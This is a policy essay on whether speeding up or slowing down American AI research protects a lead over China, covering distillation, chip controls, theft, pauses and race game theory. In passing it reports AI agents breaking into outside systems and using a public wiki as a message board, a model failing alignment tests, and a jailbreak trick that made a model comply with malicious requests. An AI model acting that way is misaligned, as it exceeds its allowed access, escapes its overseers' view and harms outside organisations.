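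The economics of shared knowledge is not reassuring about weapons, because a weapon benefits one country by harming another. Vannevar Bush thought only the government could do military research, partly because it had to be secret. He also warned that the United States could not again rely on allies to hold off an enemy while it caught up. Even so, he wanted the government to lift most wartime secrecy promptly and encourage countries to exchange scientific information.

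A software company can often fix a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it. Until it does, anyone who has found the flaw can use it against everyone who runs the software. The country with the best model for finding flaws could repair its own systems first and attack other people's in the meantime.

Some knowledge spreads slowly even though nobody is hiding it. Klaassen and McDonald use Dan Wang's term "process knowledge" for a capability that China has built over decades of industrial work and that helps it put new technology to use. They argue that when American companies moved chip production to Asia, they cut the link between design and manufacturing that had produced many improvements. China now has about 105 million manufacturing workers and the United States has 13 million. A country may need decades to recover skills like these, because experienced workers have to teach them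 to new ones. But the United States lost them by closing factories while it led the world in science.

Methods for building better AI are the secrets that matter most to the rental argument. Companies already guard them closely, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's published assessment of its research. If a Chinese lab found a much better way to train models and kept it secret, it would gain a better model and that model's discoveries. The harm would last as long as the lead, and so far rival labs have matched one another's advances within months.

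### A theorem, a drug and a broken cipher

Three imaginary Chinese discoveries show how much depends on what the discoverer does with the result:

| Discovery | What the United States loses | What it can still do | How long the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published theorem | Credit, and a head start on the next results | Use the theorem freely | Weeks or months |
| Patented drug | Money, and some control over supply | Buy the drug and study the patent | Up to about 20 years |
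| Secret break of a cipher | The privacy of its messages | Very little until it suspects the break | Until it changes the cipher, and longer for messages already sent |

If the theorem were something like the new spanning-tree algorithm, American programmers could use it the day it appeared. The discoverers would have a head start on further results equal to the time they had worked on it privately. One theorem would make no difference to the United States' position, but a steady run of them might, because ambitious young mathematicians want to work where the exciting results are, and some would choose China.

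A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and clinical trials use up a good part of that. Suppose a Chinese company sells the drug to 100,000 Americans for 12 years and charges each of them $20,000 a year more than it costs to make. Americans would pay an extra $24 billion. That is a loss, but the patients would get the treatment, and other companies could make cheap copies once the patent expired. American law also allows the federal government to use a patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays reasonable compensation. A shortage would be more dangerous than a high price, and if all the factories were in China, it could cause one by stopping exports in a crisis.

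A secret break of a *cipher* can do far more damage, because the victim goes on trusting it. Germany used its Enigma machines until the end of the Second World War while the Allies read many of the messages. Nobody can predict how long such a secret will last. It ends when the victim becomes suspicious, replaces the cipher for another reason, or finds the same weakness.

Researchers elsewhere sometimes make the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT independently invented essentially the same method and made it public in 1977, and it now bears their initials, RSA. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. Britain had the method to itself for four years, but the MIT researchers got the credit and founded a company on it.

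In 2026, people were using AI to break codes, both openly and in secret. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK so everyone could take it into account, while MiniMax reserved some of M4's abilities for approved Chinese institutions. If American models were a few months behind, American researchers might find the same breaks a few months later. That would be soon enough to protect new messages but not old ones, because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic for years and read it once it has the method. The United States can reduce this danger by testing its ciphers with the best models it has and replacing weak ciphers early.

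## Would speeding up American research protect its lead?

If American labs worked 20% faster for a year, their lead would grow by at most about two and a half months. It would probably grow by less, because Chinese labs copy some American work and could speed up in response. Tighter chip controls and better laboratory security could protect the lead about as well without making AI more dangerous. Whether speeding up is still worth the risks, as stated in premise 7, depends mainly on how bad a Chinese lead would be and how much speeding up raises the chance of a catastrophe.

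### What a faster pace would add

The formula for how fast a slowdown uses up the lead also works in reverse. Suppose American labs work at *a* times their present speed and Chinese labs do their own research at *b* times theirs, while a share s of Chinese progress still comes from American work. China then advances by (1−s)b + sa each month, so the American lead grows by

(1−s)(a−b) months.

If American labs worked 20% faster for a year (a = 1.2), they would gain the following, measured in months of work at today's speed:

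| China's own research | China copies nothing (s = 0) | Half of Chinese progress is copied (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed as now | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 10% faster | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 20% faster | 0 | 0 |

Going 20% faster would also be expensive. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Forethought assumes in its analysis, a lab would need 44% more compute for research. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already planned to spend a combined $650 billion this year.

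The government could help by not imposing the rules that safety advocates want. But if those rules would affect the race by only 1 or 2%, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, this would add at most about a week a year to the lead.

### How much do Chinese labs copy?

Chinese labs distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic, and also use them as tools in their own AI research, so a better American model helps them in both ways. In July, Anthropic called for tighter controls and said that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

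Nobody has measured how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the labs' business depends. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said that distillation lets labs avoid investing in their own training data. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors.

Chan thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but do not fully explain China's progress. He says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another.

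Distillation is better for keeping up than for overtaking, because someone else must build the stronger model first and let outsiders use it. American companies could prevent distillation by keeping their best models to themselves, but then American scientists couldn't use those models either.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing down at home would also slow China, which assumes that the same copying matters a great deal. The more China's progress depends on copying American models, the less the United States gains by speeding up and the less it loses by slowing down. So nobody can consistently say both that China owes its progress to American models and that a slower America would quickly fall behind.

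### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. He argues that a state's hackers could easily steal the labs' secrets, and that the United States should not let its labs build more advanced models until they can resist such attacks. Parrack also doubts that a lead is worth much without better security, and cites RAND's finding that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state.

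If China stole an American model, it would still need chips to run it, and would fall behind again unless it stole the next one or used the first to improve its own research. Even so, better security may protect the American lead more than faster research would. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that a theft wipes out a lead of 7.5 months. The expected loss is 1.5 months a year, which is more than the 1.2 months that a 20% faster pace would add if half of Chinese progress is copied.

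### Would China speed up too?

American pressure has made China work harder before. Chan says American restrictions, especially the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority. Nvidia alone held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had 41% of it in 2025.

If American labs sped up, Chinese labs would find it harder to do the same because they are short of chips. But Beijing could pool the country's chips for one lab. When CSIS considered this in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and CSIS thought China could get that many. Training runs have since grown, and so has the gap between the two countries' chip supplies.

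A sprint might also change what Chinese labs aim for. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If Washington declared a race to superintelligence, those companies might start to take it seriously too.

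*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Such a war could destroy the American lead, because American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan.

### Setbacks from haste

Rushing can cause delays, and Parrack cites OpenAI's problems over the summer as an example. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face, used a German software wiki as a message board, and got into a private Australian portal for health statistics. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

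OpenAI also had to pause training. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

A two-month delay at every American lab would cancel the gain from ten months of working 20% faster. But these setbacks hit one company while its American rivals kept going, so they did little harm to the national lead. A worse accident could stop the whole industry. In June a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days, although Anthropic thought the danger was minor. After a disaster, Congress might shut every frontier lab for much longer.

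### What speed has going for it

Supporters of acceleration can reply that talented researchers go to the fastest companies. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American labs attract researchers, many of them Chinese, with higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A slower company might lose some of these researchers.

How much a slowdown would hurt recruitment depends on how much more compute American labs have than Chinese ones. Suppose American labs could spend only 15% of their compute on improving AI, the cap Larsen and Dean propose, while Chinese labs went on spending 64%. If an American lab had 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute, as Parrack assumes, its researchers would have about a fifth less compute to work with than their Chinese counterparts. If it had ten times as much, as the Institute for Progress estimated in December for the two countries' top five labs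 taken together, its researchers would have more than twice as much as their counterparts.

Some researchers also want their employers to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that other companies then took more interest in that practice.

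Stronger models also help defend against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. But stronger models help attackers too, and Hacktron reportedly used Claude to break into OpenAI. Defenders need either a better model than the attackers have or enough time to make repairs before the attackers catch up, and neither requires the fastest possible progress.

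The most interesting argument for speed is that a bigger lead would make AI safer. Anthropic says that when Chinese labs are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A country a year ahead could stop for several months at the most dangerous point and still be ahead. But this only works if the leader does stop, and officials who treat any delay as helping China would probably oppose a pause then too. The argument also supports other ways of lengthening the lead, including slowing China down.

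### Chip controls

Anthropic claims that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in their chip controls and stop distillation, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead starts at 7.5 months and American labs keep their present speed, China would have to work about 19% more slowly than now for the lead to reach 12 months after two years. For it to reach 24 months, China would have to make only 7.5 months of progress in those two years, less than a third of its present speed. A 12-month lead looks achievable, but a 24-month lead looks very hard to reach, because even if half of China's progress came from American work and that half stopped entirely, the lead would grow to only 19.5 months.

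The biggest loophole was remote access, because export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance used this loophole to train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close it, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

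In November the Commerce Department issued a new rule without Congress. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, says the rule stops Chinese developers from renting American compute in foreign data centres. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries from which traders often divert chips to China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

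Rhodium estimates that the American compute advantage over China in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 if the United States strictly enforced controls on remote access and smuggling and stopped exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China. If it instead let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud firms, the advantage would fall to between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1 by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing.

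If strict controls immediately halved Chinese labs' compute, the square-root rule implies that their own research would run at about 71% of its present speed. After two years, the American lead would grow from 7.5 months to about 14.5, or to 11 if half of Chinese progress depends on American work. If American labs instead worked 20% faster for those two years, the lead would grow to between 9.9 and 12.3 months. By this rough calculation, controls would extend the lead slightly more, without requiring American labs to speed up.

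Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that the controls would make China self-reliant sooner, whereas selling it chips would keep it dependent. Chan partly agrees, as he thinks the controls slow Chinese AI now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He wants the government to put most of its effort into other parts of AI policy. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if China struggled to make chips, but only 5 to 1 if it did well.

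The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues more confidently that controls will last. It calculates that even if Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If so, selling chips to China would help it immediately, while the self-reliance Huang warned about would take years.

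### Security, open models and research money

Better laboratory security protects the lead whether American labs go faster or slower. It would slow research somewhat, since staff would be watched more closely and have less access to one another's code. Parrack thinks labs would probably need government help to resist a foreign state, and sees the extra time as a reason for pacing.

An American open-weight model would give American scientists an alternative to renting the best model from a Chinese company. They could run the American model on their own machines, and no one could withdraw it. At present, many of them would have to choose a Chinese open-weight model instead. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and that Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama, once the usual choice. But Chinese labs could download an American model too, and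 anyone could remove its safeguards. Releasing a model a few months behind the frontier would give away less, and the model would still be useful to most scientists.

Public research money has no effect on which country has the best model, but it pays for the people and laboratories that most science still depends on. It is also cheap compared with frontier AI. The four big technology companies spend $650 billion a year, so in a little over a day they spend as much as civilian federal research facilities lost in the whole 2025 financial year. Restoring that money would be an easy place to start for someone concerned mainly with scientific leadership.

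### How the United States could slow down at home

A slowdown needn't be all or nothing. Lifland and colleagues set out four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, until better rules are ready.
2. Minimum shares of compute for other work, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
3. A limit on the models that companies may use to do AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
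4. A limit on total risk, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe each month, with independent assessors to enforce it.

They prefer the fourth option but think it would be the hardest to do well. The second would leave at most 5% of compute for improving AI. For a lab that now uses 64%, the square-root rule implies research at about 28% of its present speed, which would use up a 7.5-month lead in ten months if China copied nothing. The third would restrict American researchers to models whose age in months exceeds the country's lead, so Chinese researchers might have slightly better AI assistants. More compute could make up for this, but a minimum model age of four or five months would be safer for the lead.

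Larsen and Dean want AI companies to record every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, with an independent auditor to check them. Competitors could then see whether a company that claimed to be slowing down really was. Their 15% cap would gain a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

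Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a conditional pause by a single company. The company would stop trying to make its models more capable, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if no other company followed. He was answering Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that mainly ask labs to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagrees with Alexander but thinks the practical difference between their positions may be small. A short pause by one company would set that company back far more than the country, because other American labs would keep working.

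A national slowdown would need an agreement among the companies on what counts as slow, a way to check that they comply, and government support. Leicht and Singer noted in September that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. The White House has since published an accord on superintelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators inside each company.

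### Can the United States make a deal with China?

An agreement with China would allow both countries to slow down without either falling behind. The historian Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country considering slowing AI must make a serious effort to ensure that China holds back too.

In September China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attributed this partly to Chinese suspicion that the United States wanted to hold back China's economy, and thought Beijing's position might change once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. The same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

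On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting adds little, according to jacquesthibs. Three days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown.

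A hotline and a promise of guardrails are much weaker than a limit on research. Neither country would accept such a limit without a way to check that the other was complying, and Leicht and Singer say that the science of checking is still at an early stage. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To establish that, each country would need something like Larsen and Dean's audits, carried out by auditors the other side trusted.

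### When is extra speed worth the risk?

Speeding up is worthwhile if

Speeding up American AI research is worth the risk if it lowers the expected harm from a Chinese lead by more than it raises the expected harm from an AI catastrophe. The expected harm of each outcome is its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause.

The table uses made-up numbers and sets the harm of a catastrophe at 100:

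| Case | Harm of a Chinese lead | Fall in its chance | Rise in the chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only scientific leadership is at stake | 5 | 5 points | 1 point | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| China could dominate America militarily | 50 | 5 points | 1 point | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| The same, but China copies and speeds up | 50 | 1 point | 1 point | 0.5 | 1 | No |
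| Only science is at stake, and haste is nearly safe | 5 | 5 points | 0.1 points | 0.25 | 0.1 | Yes |

The second row shows why most supporters of speeding up research talk about war. An argument for speed based on scientific leadership works only if speeding up adds very little danger or if losing that leadership is almost as bad as military defeat.

Supporters can add that a Chinese lead would make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If a Chinese lead raised the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, the harm of that lead would rise by 4. The benefit in the first row would then rise from 0.25 to 0.45,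 which is still less than the harm from speeding up.

The added danger from speeding up depends on what people would do with more time. Amodei thinks another year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are finally capable enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little, or that the models are already safe, will think haste barely raises the chance of catastrophe and will favour speed.

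Chip controls and security do well in this comparison because they reduce the chance of a Chinese lead without hurrying American labs. A government that had already adopted them would also gain less from speeding up research, because a Chinese lead would already be less likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the beliefs motivating a race to superintelligence are true, the race would defeat its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

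On these assumptions, a country close to victory would give its rival a reason to attack. China might bomb or hack American data centres before the United States could finish, hoping to keep the war limited. China would have no such reason if it didn't realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. Keeping the project secret would also be difficult, because data centres of that size are hard to hide. China might instead hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

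Speeding up research gains the United States little if China can steal the work, as the Soviet Union stole from the Manhattan Project. But if China can't steal the work, it has more reason to attack.

Even without a war, the country that won the race might lose control of its own system. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so only a very rapid leap would give one country a decisive advantage. A rapid leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. If the winner did keep control, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overthrow their own government, ending the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

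Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other country holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1−q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

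The result depends on how much a government values being the sole winner. If it values this at 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the other side does, and the situation becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman reject such a high value because of the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship. Someone who thinks those dangers are small has no reason to agree.

They also show how a country could race despite fearing disaster. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad. The United States will race, but it would wait if an agreement and inspections reduced that 20% to 5%. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium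 on superintelligence.

The best reply is that a country can want better models for its chemists and mathematicians without seeking superintelligence or a decisive military advantage over China. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their hope for a treaty also depends on governments being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. That is difficult in 2026 because the models companies sell to scientists also help to build the next generation of models.

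But this reply weakens other parts of the case for speed. If AI improves gradually enough to avoid the trap, a country that falls behind can probably catch up, which makes Brose's warning that it may never recover its lead much less convincing. If AI improves fast enough to make a lead permanent, the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe return. Supporters of speed therefore have to argue that AI will improve fast enough to decide who leads in science for many years, but not fast enough to frighten a nuclear rival or escape its makers' control.
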